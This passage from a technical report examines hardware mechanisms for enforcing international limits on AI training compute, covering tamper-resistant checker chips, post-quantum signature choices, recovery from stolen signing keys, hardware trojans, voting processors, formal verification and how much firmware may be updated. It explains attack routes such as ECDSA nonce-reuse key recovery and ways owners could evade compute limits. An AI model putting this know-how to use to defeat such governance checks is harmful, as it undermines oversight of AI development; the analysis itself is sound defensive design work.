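- Recreating the key may take seconds, whereas an active sensor can respond in about a millisecond. A fast attack could succeed before the device notices that the key has changed.
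- Destroying the key stops the accelerator only if the accelerator needs something encrypted with it, such as its firmware. An attacker who obtains one unencrypted copy of that firmware, perhaps from a rogue employee of the manufacturer, could use it on every device.
- The key has to pass through wires and registers when the chip uses it. Attackers could read it there with fine probes or a laser.

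Some PUFs can generate many different keys, so no single key has to appear repeatedly. This doesn't help with stored data, because the chip needs the same key each time it decrypts the data. Petrie and Aarne propose arranging the enclosure so that nobody can reach the wires without first destroying the PUF.

Whichever method the factory uses, when a chip is retired, the owner should erase its key under observation, and the blocs should remove the key's public half from their tables. Otherwise somebody could buy a discarded checker and use it to certify work it never did.

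### Signatures that must last ten years

If chips with checkers come into wide use between 2030 and 2034 and serve for ten years, some will still be running in 2044, so the blocs need signatures that nobody will be able to forge even then. The table compares the main candidates and gives sizes in bytes.

| Scheme | Public key | Signature | What its security rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA P-256 | 64 | 64 | Elliptic curves |
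| ML-DSA-44 | 1,312 | 2,420 | Structured lattices |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 | 4,627 | Structured lattices |
| LMS, up to 1,024 signatures | 56 | 1,452 | Hash functions |
| XMSS, up to 1,024 signatures | 68 | 2,500 | Hash functions |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 32 | 7,856 | Hash functions |
| SLH-DSA-256s | 64 | 29,792 | Hash functions |

Elliptic-curve signatures are small and fast, but a large quantum computer could forge them. US federal agencies must move their most important systems to quantum-resistant signatures by the end of 2031 and the rest by 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. A checker that relied on elliptic curves alone would still be in use after both deadlines.

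They also fail if the signer ever repeats a random number. An ECDSA signature contains a number s = (h + rd)/u, where h is the hash of the message, d is the private key, u is a secret random number and r depends only on u. (The calculation uses remainders, so division means multiplying by an inverse.) Two signatures with the same u give

u = (h₁ − h₂)/(s₁ − s₂) and d = (s₁u − h₁)/r.

Sony made this mistake when it signed software for the PlayStation 3. Hackers demonstrated the flaw in December 2010, and the private key could then be used to sign programs that the consoles accepted as genuine.

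ML-DSA replaces elliptic curves with lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Regenscheid (2026), in slides for the US standards agency NIST, considers quantum-resistant schemes comparable in speed to common ones. Their larger keys or signatures can cause trouble where bandwidth is scarce, as in satellite navigation.

Hash-based schemes need fewer assumptions. In a simple version, the signer chooses 256 pairs of secret numbers and publishes their hashes. To sign a message, the signer reveals one number from each pair, depending on whether the corresponding bit of the message's hash is 0 or 1. Anyone can then hash the revealed numbers and compare the results with the published hashes.

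Such a key is safe for only one signature. A second signature reveals the other number in about half of the pairs, and a forger can then choose either value for those bits. After m signatures, about 256/2^(m−1) bits are still fixed. After four signatures, about 32 bits are fixed, so a forger can find a matching message in about 2^32 attempts, which is easy for an ordinary computer. LMS and XMSS use a more compact version, in which a single reuse can make forgery practical.

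LMS and XMSS combine many one-time keys in a Merkle tree like the one in a transparency log, and the root of the tree is the public key. A tree with 10 levels holds 1,024 one-time keys, more than enough for the 40 quarterly updates in ten years. Emergency broadcasts every ten minutes would use about 526,000 keys over the same period and require a tree with 20 levels.

The signer must keep a record, called the state, of which one-time keys it has used. Restoring an ordinary backup can make this record out of date. Suppose bloc A's signing device breaks down after using 17 keys. If A restores a backup made when the device had used only 12, the device will sign the next update with key 13 again. Two sites with the same private key could also reuse a one-time key. A would have to give each site its own set of one-time keys and never restore an old copy.

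SLH-DSA avoids the problem by using a structure so large that the signer can pick its keys without keeping a record, but its signatures are larger and signing is slower. NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* lists an April 2026 draft with more versions of SLH-DSA for keys that sign only a limited number of times, as an approver's key would.

### The lattice results of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, based on results that an internal Claude model found. The main result is a quantum algorithm for certain problems on structured lattices. These lattices have a repeating pattern that makes ML-DSA and the related encryption scheme ML-KEM efficient. As the pattern gets larger, the algorithm's running time grows much more slowly than that of earlier attacks.

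The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers, found no practical danger at present. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) says that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few for the attack to work against the smallest versions of the two standards. Older attacks need much less computation at those sizes, but are still infeasible.

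The panel nevertheless expects somebody to improve the attack soon. It also mentions separate recent attacks on structured lattices that run slightly faster than exponential time without a quantum computer. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that Anthropic itself has less long-term confidence in structured lattices than before, but more in lattices without the repeating pattern.

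On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its standards and told organisations to speed up the switch to them. It also plans to retire older schemes sooner, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*. Those older schemes may also be at risk for other reasons. On 2 December, US agencies announced that AI companies had made discoveries that affected "some cryptographic systems currently in use" but did not pose an immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

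CIRG recommends using the highest security level an application can support, combining schemes with different mathematical foundations, and building systems in which each scheme can be replaced quickly. For the blocs, the first recommendation means choosing ML-DSA-87 over ML-DSA-44. The standards reach higher security levels by adding components instead of enlarging each one, and each added component also makes the new attack harder to carry out.

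To combine two signature schemes, the checker would count an approver's vote only if it carries a valid signature from each scheme. A forger would then have to break both schemes. If either signature were enough, the system would be only as secure as the weaker scheme.

Caliptra, the open root of trust described earlier, pairs ML-DSA with a conventional elliptic-curve signature. This helps if somebody finds a way to break ML-DSA with an ordinary computer. But a large quantum computer would break the elliptic-curve signature, and with an improved version of Anthropic's attack, it might break ML-DSA too. A hash-based signature such as SLH-DSA doesn't share this weakness. If three approvers each signed with both ML-DSA-87 and SLH-DSA-256s, their signatures would take up about 103 kilobytes, which is little for an update that also contains firmware.

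Replacing a signature scheme is harder than combining two. Medam and Bruce point out that cars stay on the road for 10 to 20 years, while their boot code and root keys often can't change after manufacture. The checker has the same problem. Most of its signature software can be part of the updatable firmware, but the fixed code that checks the first layer has to last as long as the chip. A hash-based scheme is a sensible choice for that code, which needs a hash function anyway.

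The blocs also have to introduce a new signature scheme before the old one fails. Once anyone can forge the old signatures, a checker cannot verify a message announcing the new scheme. If two schemes are in use and one is broken, the other can still authenticate the change. The list of approvers should specify which schemes each key requires, so that an attacker cannot make a checker fall back to a broken one.

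Such changes take years even among cooperative parties. In February 2026, ICANN asked for comments on a new algorithm for the DNSSEC root key. Its *Proposed Root KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) summarises 12 responses, which ranged from broad support to technical concerns.

### How firmware signing has failed

Strong cryptography doesn't help if the maker loses the key or the device checks the wrong thing. Three cases from the computer industry are relevant to the blocs.

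In 2023, extortionists published data stolen from the computer maker MSI. The data included private keys for signing the firmware of dozens of products, and keys for Intel's Boot Guard, a form of secure boot, for more than a hundred products. The matching Boot Guard keys are fixed in the hardware, so MSI could not replace them on computers it had already sold. It advised customers to get firmware only from its official website. A checker should therefore have room for replacement keys.

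A year later, the security company Binarly reported that hundreds of computer models from several large manufacturers relied on a test key. A firmware supplier had provided it as a sample and labelled it "DO NOT TRUST", but the manufacturers never replaced it, and the private half had leaked online. Each manufacturer had to prepare new firmware for its own models. Observers at the checker factory could prevent test keys from being left in place by comparing the keys in finished chips with the agreed list.

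The third failure was in the signature check. Some Supermicro servers have a management controller that verifies new firmware before installing it. The uploaded file contained a table listing the parts to hash. An attacker could change the table so that the controller checked an untouched copy of the original firmware and installed something else. Supermicro issued a repair in early 2025, but researchers found a way around it within months and the company had to issue another. The manifest check described earlier avoids this error, as long as the checker hashes each file in full.

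### Recovering from a theft in bloc B

Suppose that somebody steals bloc B's update key, but not its root key. If two signatures are enough to change the rules, the recovery could go like this:

1. B finds an entry in the public log with a signature it never made. It announces the theft in a message signed with its root key.
2. A and C stop signing anything that relies on B's old key.
3. B generates a new update key in a fresh ceremony and uses it to sign the new list of approvers, which proves that the key works.
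4. B and at least one other bloc sign the list with their root keys.
5. The next weekly licences require the new list, which forces owners to install it.
6. B destroys the remaining copies of the old key.

A thief working with A might already have signed a harmful update. If updates have to wait two weeks in the public log, the new list can arrive first, and checkers will then reject the update because it names the old list. This works only if a list that merely replaces a stolen key is exempt from the waiting period.

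Theft of B's root key is more serious. The table shows what could happen if the thief has both of B's keys and a new list needs as many root signatures as an update needs update signatures.

| Situation | Two of three blocs must sign | All three must sign, but two can extend old rules |
|---|---|---|
| The thief acts alone | No change | No change |
| The thief works with A | They can pass any rule | They can extend the old rules |
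| A and C want to replace B's keys | They can do it without B | They need B's signature |
| B has lost every copy of its keys | A and C can replace them | Nobody can change the rules |

Each bloc should register a spare root key in advance and keep it at another site, especially under unanimity. Checkers could accept the spare only for replacing that bloc's own keys, which would limit the damage if someone stole it.

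B might also refuse to replace a stolen key. It may not believe the theft happened, or it may want to keep the option of signing a secret extension and blaming the thief. Under the two-of-three rule, A and C can remove B's keys from the list. If two signatures are still required, A and C each gain a veto, and B has no vote until it registers new keys. A and C could also invent a theft to exclude B.

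Under unanimity, A and C can't remove B's keys, so the blocs would have to agree on an expiry date beforehand. For example, each key could expire after three years, and new rules would then need signatures only from blocs with a valid key. B would lose its veto if it didn't renew. But a pandemic or a hardware problem like those that delayed the DNSSEC root key could prevent B from renewing in time, so the blocs would need a grace period.

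Three years is a long time to tolerate a stolen key, so the blocs could allow A and C, acting together, to suspend B's key until B replaces it. During the suspension, nobody could pass new rules, and A and C could only extend the old ones, as they already can, so a false accusation would gain them little. This fails if A is working with the thief, because A would never agree to the suspension. But if C could suspend the key alone, every extension during the suspension would need both A and C, and C could shut down everyone's accelerators by refusing to sign.

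## Protecting the checker from its owner and its makers

A company that wants to defeat its checkers has them in its own building, along with tools, skilled staff and plenty of time, whereas a spy who wants bloc B's update key has to break into a vault. Ordinary server chips offer poor protection against an attacker with that kind of access. The theft of attestation keys described earlier was one of three physical attacks on server processors in the autumn of 2025, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). The checker therefore needs a casing that either shows tampering or responds to it.

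### Casings that show tampering

Petrie and Aarne expect a tamper-evident casing to be quicker to build than one that responds to tampering, because it probably needs no battery or self-destruct mechanism. They suggest starting with methods that nuclear inspectors use, such as seals and round-the-clock cameras. They estimate that adapting these methods to AI data centres would take 2 to 10 person-years, and that the adapted methods could be in use within one to three years.

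Attackers can apparently defeat some Cold War seals, but doing this to thousands of casings unnoticed is much harder than doing it once. Suppose bloc B has opened 200 of its 20,000 casings. An inspector who examines 300 at random has a 95% chance of picking at least one opened casing. If B has opened only one, to copy the key inside, the chance is 1.5%. Tamper evidence is therefore much better at preventing a large forbidden training run than at protecting a single key. Both figures assume that the inspector recognises the damage.

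Aarne and Petrie propose several measures to help inspectors. Every device would record when it was switched off, and its owner would have to explain why. Failed devices would go to a trusted facility for destruction, so that nobody could report a working chip as broken and keep it. A trusted party could install cameras that show the machines but reveal nothing about the computations.

### Casings that respond

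A tamper-responsive casing must first detect an intrusion. In one common method, a fine conductor winds back and forth through the whole wall, and the device measures the conductor's capacitance or resistance, which changes if anything breaks it. Another method measures how radio waves behave inside the casing, though its developers have so far tested it only with metal probes. Additional sensors can detect radiation, lasers, abnormal voltages and sudden temperature changes.

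The sensors need a backup battery. A key derived from the wall, described earlier, works without one but may react too slowly on its own.

Dalrymple also proposes that the casing emit electromagnetic and ultrasonic noise to mask signals that leak from the chip. Dalrymple thinks it should be physically possible to list and block every way of getting information out of a closed volume, but calls protection against physical attack "less clearly possible" than secure software.

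What the device should do after an alarm depends on what the blocs want to prevent.

| Response | What it achieves | Can it be added to existing designs? |
|---|---|---|
| Erase all keys and data | Protects the model and prevents false certificates, but the accelerator may still work | Yes |
| Discharge capacitors into the chip | Destroys vulnerable circuits with excess voltage | Yes |
| Connect antifuses, tiny links spread through the chip | Permanently changes settings that the chip needs | No, the designer has to build them in |
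| Ignite nanothermite on the chip | Destroys the circuits with heat | Possibly, but it is experimental |

If the blocs only verify past use, erasing the keys is enough, as long as they find out that the keys were erased. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each device regularly send an "all OK" signal, so that inspectors can investigate any device that goes silent. Enforcement, however, requires the accelerator itself to stop working. A 2025 talk at the security conference BSides Las Vegas argued that physical destruction gives stronger guarantees than erasing keys, and that existing industrial parts could destroy the hardware more cheaply than nanothermite.

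Destruction makes false alarms expensive. If one casing in 1,000 gave a false alarm each year, a site with 20,000 individually enclosed accelerators would lose 20 a year. A saboteur could also set off the sensors. The device could respond only when two sensors detect tampering, but an attacker might then need to disable only one of them. Petrie and Aarne prefer many sensors that can each trigger the response alone, which gives better security but more false alarms.

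### Heat, repairs and the size of the casing

An Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which has to escape from an otherwise sealed casing. The casing wall can run between the chip and its cooler, but then it must be very thin and conduct heat well. Or the casing can enclose the cooler too, with air or liquid carrying the heat out. To let air through the wall, Petrie and Aarne suggest a metal-coated foam with no straight line of sight to the inside, and radio sensors that would detect a change in the foam's shape. Liquid could cross the wall in pipes, or a closed loop inside could pass its heat to a second loop outside.

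Repairs are a greater problem for large casings. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, the run stopped 466 times in 54 days, and confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected stops. That is at most about 360 hardware faults, or 0.15 per GPU per year. The table applies this rate to casings of different sizes, up to Nvidia's 72-GPU rack.

| Casing around | GPUs inside | Hardware faults a year | Main advantage | Main drawback |
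|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chip | 1 | 0.15 | Attackers need very advanced tools | Engineers must fit it to each chip design |
| One tray | 4 | 0.6 | Standard dimensions | One breach exposes four GPUs |
| One rack | 72 | 11 | Quick to design, and fast links stay inside | One breach exposes 72 GPUs |

A casing around the whole rack could remove the need to encrypt NVLink. Encryption noticeably slowed training in the B200 tests described earlier. But nobody should be able to open the casing once it is closed, because someone could tamper with the hardware while pretending to repair it. Failed GPUs therefore couldn't be replaced, and if each fault permanently disabled one GPU, the rack would lose about 33 of its 72 GPUs in four years.

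The real loss would be smaller, because some faults clear after a restart and others affect different parts of the cluster. Still, a sealed rack is practical only if most problems can be fixed from outside or the rack contains plenty of spare GPUs. Spares work better in Nvidia's racks, where every GPU connects to central switches, than in Google's TPU clusters, where data passes from chip to chip and one failure disrupts the routes.

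The blocs could also combine casings of two sizes. One around each chip would protect the checker, while a lockable one around the rack would make it harder to bring in tools to attack the inner casing. Technicians could then open the rack under supervision.

### What certification covers

The US standard FIPS 140-3 sets four security levels for devices that store cryptographic keys. At level 4, the highest, the casing must detect penetration from any direction and immediately erase all unprotected keys, even without external power. The device must also withstand abnormal temperatures, abnormal voltages and deliberately induced faults.

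In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with the top rating, level 4, sold by IBM and the company Private Machines. IBM's *A Synopsis of z Systems Crypto Hardware* says its modules detect probes, manipulated power, radiation and abnormal temperatures. NIST's *Certificate #4558* gives the IBM 4770 an overall level of 4, but under the older FIPS 140-2. That certificate was due to lapse on 21 September 2026, like all others under that standard. Gervis (2025) explains in *What Happens on September 21, 2026?* that vendors can no longer use lapsed certificates to support new sales to US federal bodies. Level 4 appears to be rare under the new standard. In May 2026, the manufacturer Utimaco (2026) described its own level 3 certification as one of "the highest current FIPS levels".

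Even a level 4 certificate would leave out much of what the blocs need. It covers the erasure of keys, but not the destruction of an expensive processor next to them. The certified devices are also much smaller than an AI server and don't have to remove 1,200 watts of heat per chip.

Certification also does not show how long a device would resist attack by a state. IBM and Private Machines publish little about their defences, which is common in hardware security because attackers have the advantage. Nobody has publicly broken their current devices, but a state that had done so would keep it secret. In 2001, two Cambridge researchers extracted a key from an older IBM module by exploiting its software, leaving the casing intact.

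Published research offers limited help. In *SoK*, Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor criticise recent work on tamper detection for circuit boards because it rarely discusses implementation errors or the security of the whole system. Commercial demand may produce better evidence, since AI companies also want to protect their models from theft. The start-up TamperSec is developing casings for AI hardware, according to a job advertisement by jonathan h. Bloc inspectors could test such products themselves.

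### Flaws that the makers could hide

A strong casing also makes it harder for the owner to see what is inside. Bloc B might worry that bloc A's engineers have included a way to shut down B's accelerators, while A might worry that a factory in B has left a way around the limit of 10^26 operations.

A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a circuit. It usually has a trigger, such as a rare sequence of inputs, and an effect, such as leaking a key or skipping a check. Ordinary tests rarely find it because they confirm that the chip does what it should, and the trojan does nothing until its trigger occurs.

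The maker can introduce a flaw at several stages:

- Design: chip companies license many circuit blocks from other firms and often know little about their security. A designer could also choose a subtly weak method that looks reasonable. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency weakened two encryption standards in this way. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, generated random numbers.
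- Fabrication: a factory can alter the chemical treatment of selected transistors so that they always give the same output. This adds no gates or wires. To find it, inspectors often have to strip the chip layer by layer and photograph it with an electron microscope, as TTI Europe (2016) explains.
- Packaging: if the checker is a chiplet, somebody could replace it with another one during assembly. Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman (2025), in *AuthenTree*, include such substitution among the main threats to packages that combine parts from several vendors.
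- Delivery: up to ten parties may have access to a chip before it reaches its user, according to Flashbots' *ZTEE2 Supply Chains*.

NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) treats trojans mainly as a danger in the early stages of the supply chain, and also examines cooperation between attackers at different stages. A bloc wouldn't solve the problem by making its checkers at home, because foreign spies can recruit staff in a domestic factory too, as an expert points out in Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Backdoors*.

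### Open designs and scans of random chips

Publishing the checker's design lets every bloc search it for flaws and lets inspectors compare finished chips against it. The published files don't reveal why a designer chose one method over another, so Aarne and Petrie want rival engineers to justify each choice to one another. They think the blocs may need to develop a new casing design together. Physical security is a less established science than chip logic, and nobody can prove a casing secure the way one can prove a property of a circuit.

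Each bloc could also make the casings for its rival's chips. Bloc A would then have a strong incentive to build casings that bloc B can't open, and B would have the same incentive when building casings for A. This wouldn't work for the checker itself, because A could hide a function in it that blocks B's accelerators.

Aarne and Petrie propose keeping one observer from each major bloc on site at all times during production. Factory machines could be locked to the approved design, and a different organisation would test the finished chips. Chips would go to test sites and customers at random, so that an attacker who compromised one batch couldn't arrange to buy it.

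They would also take about one finished device in 1,000 for extensive tests and detailed imaging. The chance of picking at least one compromised chip follows from the formula given earlier for sampled records, with p as the share of chips that inspectors pick and k as the number of compromised chips. (Aarne and Petrie mislabel this in a footnote as the chance of picking none, but use it correctly.) With 1,000 compromised chips, the chance is 63%. Inspectors could pick a compromised chip and still miss the flaw, so the last column assumes that the scan recognises only half of the compromised chips it examines.

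| Compromised chips | Chance of picking at least one | Chance of finding the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 39% |
| 5,000 | 99% | 92% |

The scans would probably expose an attempt to build a secret cluster of 20,000 compromised accelerators, but they offer little protection against a hundred compromised chips, which would be more than enough to steal a model or forge certificates. A full scan also requires stripping the chip, which destroys it, so inspectors can never fully scan the chips that go into data centres.

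*An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (2019) tested the defences then available on more than 60 chip layouts, using four trojans that a factory could insert. Every defence left gaps, and some were useless. In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) surveyed protection from design to fabrication and likewise concluded that no single technique is sufficient. They recommend several layers of defence, with the strictest checks for the most critical chips, and verification by neutral organisations. Companies would also need ways to share manufacturing data without revealing their secrets.

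Cankaya and colleagues read this as a warning about highly capable adversaries in particular. They add that no update can repair such flaws once the chips are in use. They avoid the problem with a network device that doesn't require both sides to trust any single processor.

The checker is at least easier to inspect than a whole accelerator. Petrie and Aarne estimate that designing it would take 10 to 40 person-years, a small project for the chip industry. The blocs could afford to scan far more than one in 1,000 if the checker were a separate, cheap chiplet, but they would then have to stop anyone from swapping it during assembly.

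### Programmable logic

A factory can sabotage a circuit more easily if it knows what the circuit is for. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) makes sabotage harder because the user connects the chip's regular grid of general-purpose logic blocks into a particular circuit after manufacture. When the factory makes the chip, it doesn't know which blocks will later count operations or compare signatures.

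The blocs could publish the configuration file that defines the circuit and rebuild it independently, as with firmware. They could also prepare many versions that do the same job using different blocks, and load a randomly chosen version into each checker. A trojan at a fixed place on the chip would then rarely affect the part of the circuit the attacker meant to target. The chip's regular grid of blocks may also make irregularities easier to spot in a scan.

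However, FPGAs are slower and larger than fixed circuits with the same function. The part that loads the configuration is still fixed, and a trojan there could change any circuit that the blocs load. The checker must also authenticate the configuration.

### Two processors or three

If the blocs can't agree on a trustworthy factory, each could supply its own processor. In Aarne and Petrie's version, bloc A and bloc B each design and make a processor to the same specification. Both processors receive the same data, and the device compares their outputs.

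When the two processors' outputs differ, the device cannot determine which is wrong. If one processor's approval were enough for a training run to continue, a single corrupted processor could permit any run. The device therefore has to stop the accelerator whenever the outputs differ. This prevents either bloc from secretly allowing a forbidden run, but it also lets a bloc stop its rival's accelerators by making its own processor give wrong answers.

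With a third processor, from bloc C, the device can follow the majority. If at most one processor is corrupt, any two that agree must include an honest one, so their answer is correct. (Petrie and Aarne's report prints the rule as "¾ voting", but a majority of three processors is two.)

| What happens | Two processors that must match | Three processors that vote |
|---|---|---|
| One approves a forbidden run | The run stops | The run stops |
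| One rejects a permitted run | The run stops | The run continues |
| One breaks down | The run stops | The run continues |
| Two are corrupt and cooperate | They can permit or stop any run | They can permit or stop any run |

Voting also makes the system more reliable. If each processor has a 1% chance of failing in a year, about 2% of devices with two processors will stop, or 400 out of 20,000. A device with three processors stops only if at least two of them fail, which would happen to about 0.03% of devices, or about six out of 20,000.

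A and B could act together against C in the vote, just as they could under an update rule that needs two signatures. C could demand that all three processors match, but then each bloc could again stop the others' accelerators.

Exact comparison also requires identical inputs. Three processors with separate clocks and random number generators would soon produce different results, so they would have to agree on the time and combine their random numbers. To keep the last processor from choosing a number that cancels out the others, each could publish a hash of its number before any of them reveals a number. Each processor should also have its own signing key, because a single corrupt processor could leak a shared one.

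Everyone still has to trust the component that compares the outputs. It can be much simpler than a processor, and so easier to inspect, but it also has to be protected from its owner. Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting several casings, each made by a different bloc. Redundancy might raise the cost of the security hardware from 5% to 10% of the accelerator's price, which they don't consider prohibitive.

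States outside the blocs could also rely on such a device if they don't expect the blocs to collude. But if all three processors run the same firmware, a programming error will make them all give the same wrong answer, and the vote won't reveal it.

### What engineers have proved about software

Formal verification proves mathematically that a program meets a precise specification for every possible input, whereas testing shows only that it works for the inputs somebody has tried. A computer checks the proof step by step. Engineers can verify circuit designs in a similar way.

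Four projects are relevant to the checker.

| Project | What engineers verified | What the result assumes |
|---|---|---|
| seL4, a small operating-system kernel | The code does what its specification describes. For some processors, the proofs extend to the machine code and to the separation of programs from one another | The hardware works as documented, the start-up code is correct, and other devices can't bypass the kernel to change its memory |
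| HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA | Critical parts of the software for drones and other vehicles, in some cases running on seL4 | The verified parts stay isolated from the rest, and nobody tampers with the hardware |
| OpenTitan, an open-source root of trust | Selected properties of individual circuit blocks | The surrounding circuits behave as specified, and the finished chip matches the design |
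| Nvidia's security firmware in SPARK, a programming language built for proofs | The absence of certain common errors, such as writing outside a reserved area of memory, and other properties that the programmers specify | The compiler, the processor and any code in other languages work correctly |

The original seL4 proof, finished in 2009, covered fewer than 10,000 lines of C and took about 20 person-years. In HACMS, professional attackers had access to a less critical part of an unmanned helicopter's computer and failed to disrupt the flight. The result is impressive, but a failed attack is weaker evidence than a proof, and the proofs covered only some of the helicopter's software.

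All four results assume that the hardware works correctly. If the owner disturbs the voltage at the right moment, or a trojan changes the result of a comparison, a processor can run correct firmware and still accept a forged update. The casing, the factory inspections and the redundant processors therefore also help ensure that the proofs' assumptions hold. The checker can also repeat important steps several times and compare the outcomes.

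### Can the defender win in software?

Dalrymple cites HACMS as evidence that programmers can write software with no exploitable bugs. On this view, if attackers and defenders both become as capable as possible, "the defender just wins" in software. Dalrymple expects AI to make the necessary proofs much easier to produce.

Recent progress in AI makes such proofs more valuable. The lattice results of November 2026 came from an internal Claude model that outsiders couldn't use. A bloc with a similarly advanced model might find flaws in the checker's firmware that everyone else had missed. Testing and bug bounties can't rule this out, because the other blocs would be searching with weaker tools. A proof that the firmware never writes outside its own memory holds no matter how capable the attacker's AI is.

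AI also reduces the large amount of labour that a proof like seL4's requires. AI systems now write long proofs that a computer can check, and the blocs wouldn't have to trust the system that wrote them. The proof checker is a comparatively small program that rejects any invalid step, so each bloc could run its own.

No program can check in the same way whether the specification is right. Suppose the specification for the blocs' limit omits operations with 4-bit numbers. An AI system could then produce a valid proof that the firmware meets the specification, and companies could still train far beyond 10^26 operations. AI can also help write specifications. *ATLAS* (2026) describes a system that reads a chip's design and documentation, compares them with a database of known threats, and writes security properties for engineers to verify. But proving those properties doesn't protect against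 a threat that the system overlooked.

AI-written tests have the same weakness. *Trust, but Validate the Instrument* (2026) points out that such a test may run without errors and exercise most of a design, yet fail to detect a security violation. It therefore applies each test to a correct design and to four versions with hidden flaws. The blocs could test their specifications the same way, by adding errors to the firmware and confirming that the proof then fails.

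*AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan et al., 2026) used AI to examine one module of an open-source Nvidia accelerator. The module passes commands to other parts of the chip. In a simulation, it accepted all 31 test requests without checking whether the sender had permission. This is a serious flaw unless another component filters the requests first. A proof about the module alone would have to assume that such a filter exists, and someone would have to confirm that the finished chip contains it.

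Engineers have to check more of these assumptions on larger chips. *Report for NSF Workshop on AI for Electronic Design Automation* (2026) cites industry reports that verification may take up 80% of the effort in chip design, and that the share of new chips that work at the first attempt is the lowest since 2004. According to the report, AI-generated designs are likely to add to this work because engineers will have more designs to verify.

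Dalrymple's claim is therefore most convincing for a small checker with a short, precise specification. It is much less convincing for a complete AI server, which also runs a lot of unverified driver software. Dalrymple acknowledges that moving Nvidia's drivers to seL4 and verifying them would take a great deal of work. With an interlock, the blocs would not have to trust most of that software.

The blocs could begin with the fixed code that starts the checker and verifies the first signature. This code is short, its task is easy to specify, and an error in it would last as long as the chip, whereas the blocs can fix errors in the updatable firmware by signing an update.

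## How much should be changeable after manufacture

If the blocs can repair part of the checker with a signed update, they can also use one to turn that part against the chip's owner. The designers therefore have to decide how much an update may change. From least to most flexible, the options are a fixed function, signed numbers within fixed bounds, rules in a restricted language, and arbitrary signed code. More flexibility lets the blocs correct more mistakes, but it also gives more power to a captured quorum, which is either a group of approvers who misuse enough keys to pass an update or a thief who has stolen that many.

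### From a fixed function to arbitrary code

A fixed-function checker does the same job for the life of the chip. For example, a circuit could count operations and stop the accelerator at 10^26. A captured quorum can't misuse it, because it accepts no updates, and engineers have to verify only one small circuit. But to lower the limit to 10^25, the blocs would have to replace the chips, which would take about four to eight years at the rates given earlier.

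A chip with a fixed function can still respond to signatures. In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, describes a chip that lets industrial AI hardware run only if three international bodies sign a permission every week. The same signatures would work for every device, so the bodies could stop all the chips or none of them. Buterin suggests using this in an emergency to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. But the chip couldn't apply a new limit of 10^25, and any one of the bodies could stop all the hardware by refusing to sign.

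With signed parameters, the program stays fixed but the approvers can change certain numbers in it. If the blocs allowed any limit between 10^24 and 10^27 operations, for example, a short signed message could lower the limit to 10^25. Engineers could prove once that the program works for every permitted value, so later changes would need no new proof. A captured quorum could reduce the limit to 10^24, but it couldn't read anyone's model or switch off one company's chips.

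It is hard to choose a range that will last as long as the chip. To keep pace with the sixfold yearly gain in training efficiency mentioned earlier, the limit would have to drop from 10^26 to 10^24 in about two and a half years. If the trend continued for ten years, the limit would have to be about 1.7 × 10^18, which one H100 reaches in 14 minutes. A lower bound of 10^24 would therefore stop the blocs from tightening the rule enough after about two and a half years, but a bound low enough to last ten years would let a captured quorum ban almost all serious work.

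A restricted language would let the approvers write new kinds of rules from a fixed set of building blocks, such as operation counts, dates, hashes of models and signed test results. For example, the blocs could allow a run to continue past 10^25 operations only if the model has passed an agreed test. A fixed program in the checker, called the interpreter, would apply the rule. If the language has no unlimited loops, a computer can confirm in advance that every rule always leads to a decision.

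The vocabulary also limits abuse. If the language has no instruction for sending data out and no way to name a device or its owner, nobody can openly write a rule to spy on one company. A captured quorum could still block all training, or target a technical property found mainly in one state's chips.

If the checker accepts any signed code, updates can repair everything except the fixed boot code. In the IFP essay, Ammann and Dalrymple list such updates among the design requirements, because both threats and policies will change after the chips are in use. But anyone who captured the signing quorum could then do anything the checker's wiring permits. In the interlock design, the checker handles encryption keys and reads incoming data, so malicious firmware could copy a model or disable a particular company's accelerators. A simpler checker that could only permit or block a run would limit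 the damage such firmware could do. Accepting any signed code also means that the blocs have to verify each new version from scratch.

The table shows how the four designs would cope with changes that the blocs may need.

| Change | Fixed function | Signed parameters | Restricted language | Arbitrary code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the limit to 10^25 | New chips | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Give 4-bit operations a different weight | New chips | Only if the weight is a parameter | If the checker counts them separately | Yes, if the hardware can detect them |
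| Require a test above 10^25 | New chips | Only if the designers planned for it | If the language can refer to test results | Yes |
| Fix an error in how checkers combine their counts | New chips | No | No, if the error is in the interpreter | Yes |

### The patching dilemma

A part that nobody can change protects owners from future abuse, but any errors in it are permanent. The baseline rule set, which would guarantee every owner some computing regardless of what the approvers decide, is a good example of this dilemma.

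Suppose the baseline exempts small clusters with slow outside connections. A year later, somebody finds an error in the code that measures the connection. A company in bloc B can now deliberately let its firmware expire so that its checkers fall back to the baseline. It then links hundreds of small clusters and trains past the blocs' limit. The blocs can publish a repair, but Petrie and Aarne point out that it would need the users' cooperation, which this company has no reason to give. If the blocs could force the repair on owners, they could also use a false repair to remove the baseline.

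Developers of rollups have a similar problem. A rollup processes transactions outside the Ethereum blockchain and relies on a program to prove that the results are correct. A flaw in the program could let thieves take users' money, so a security council may have the power to overrule the program. But a corrupt or hacked council could approve a theft.

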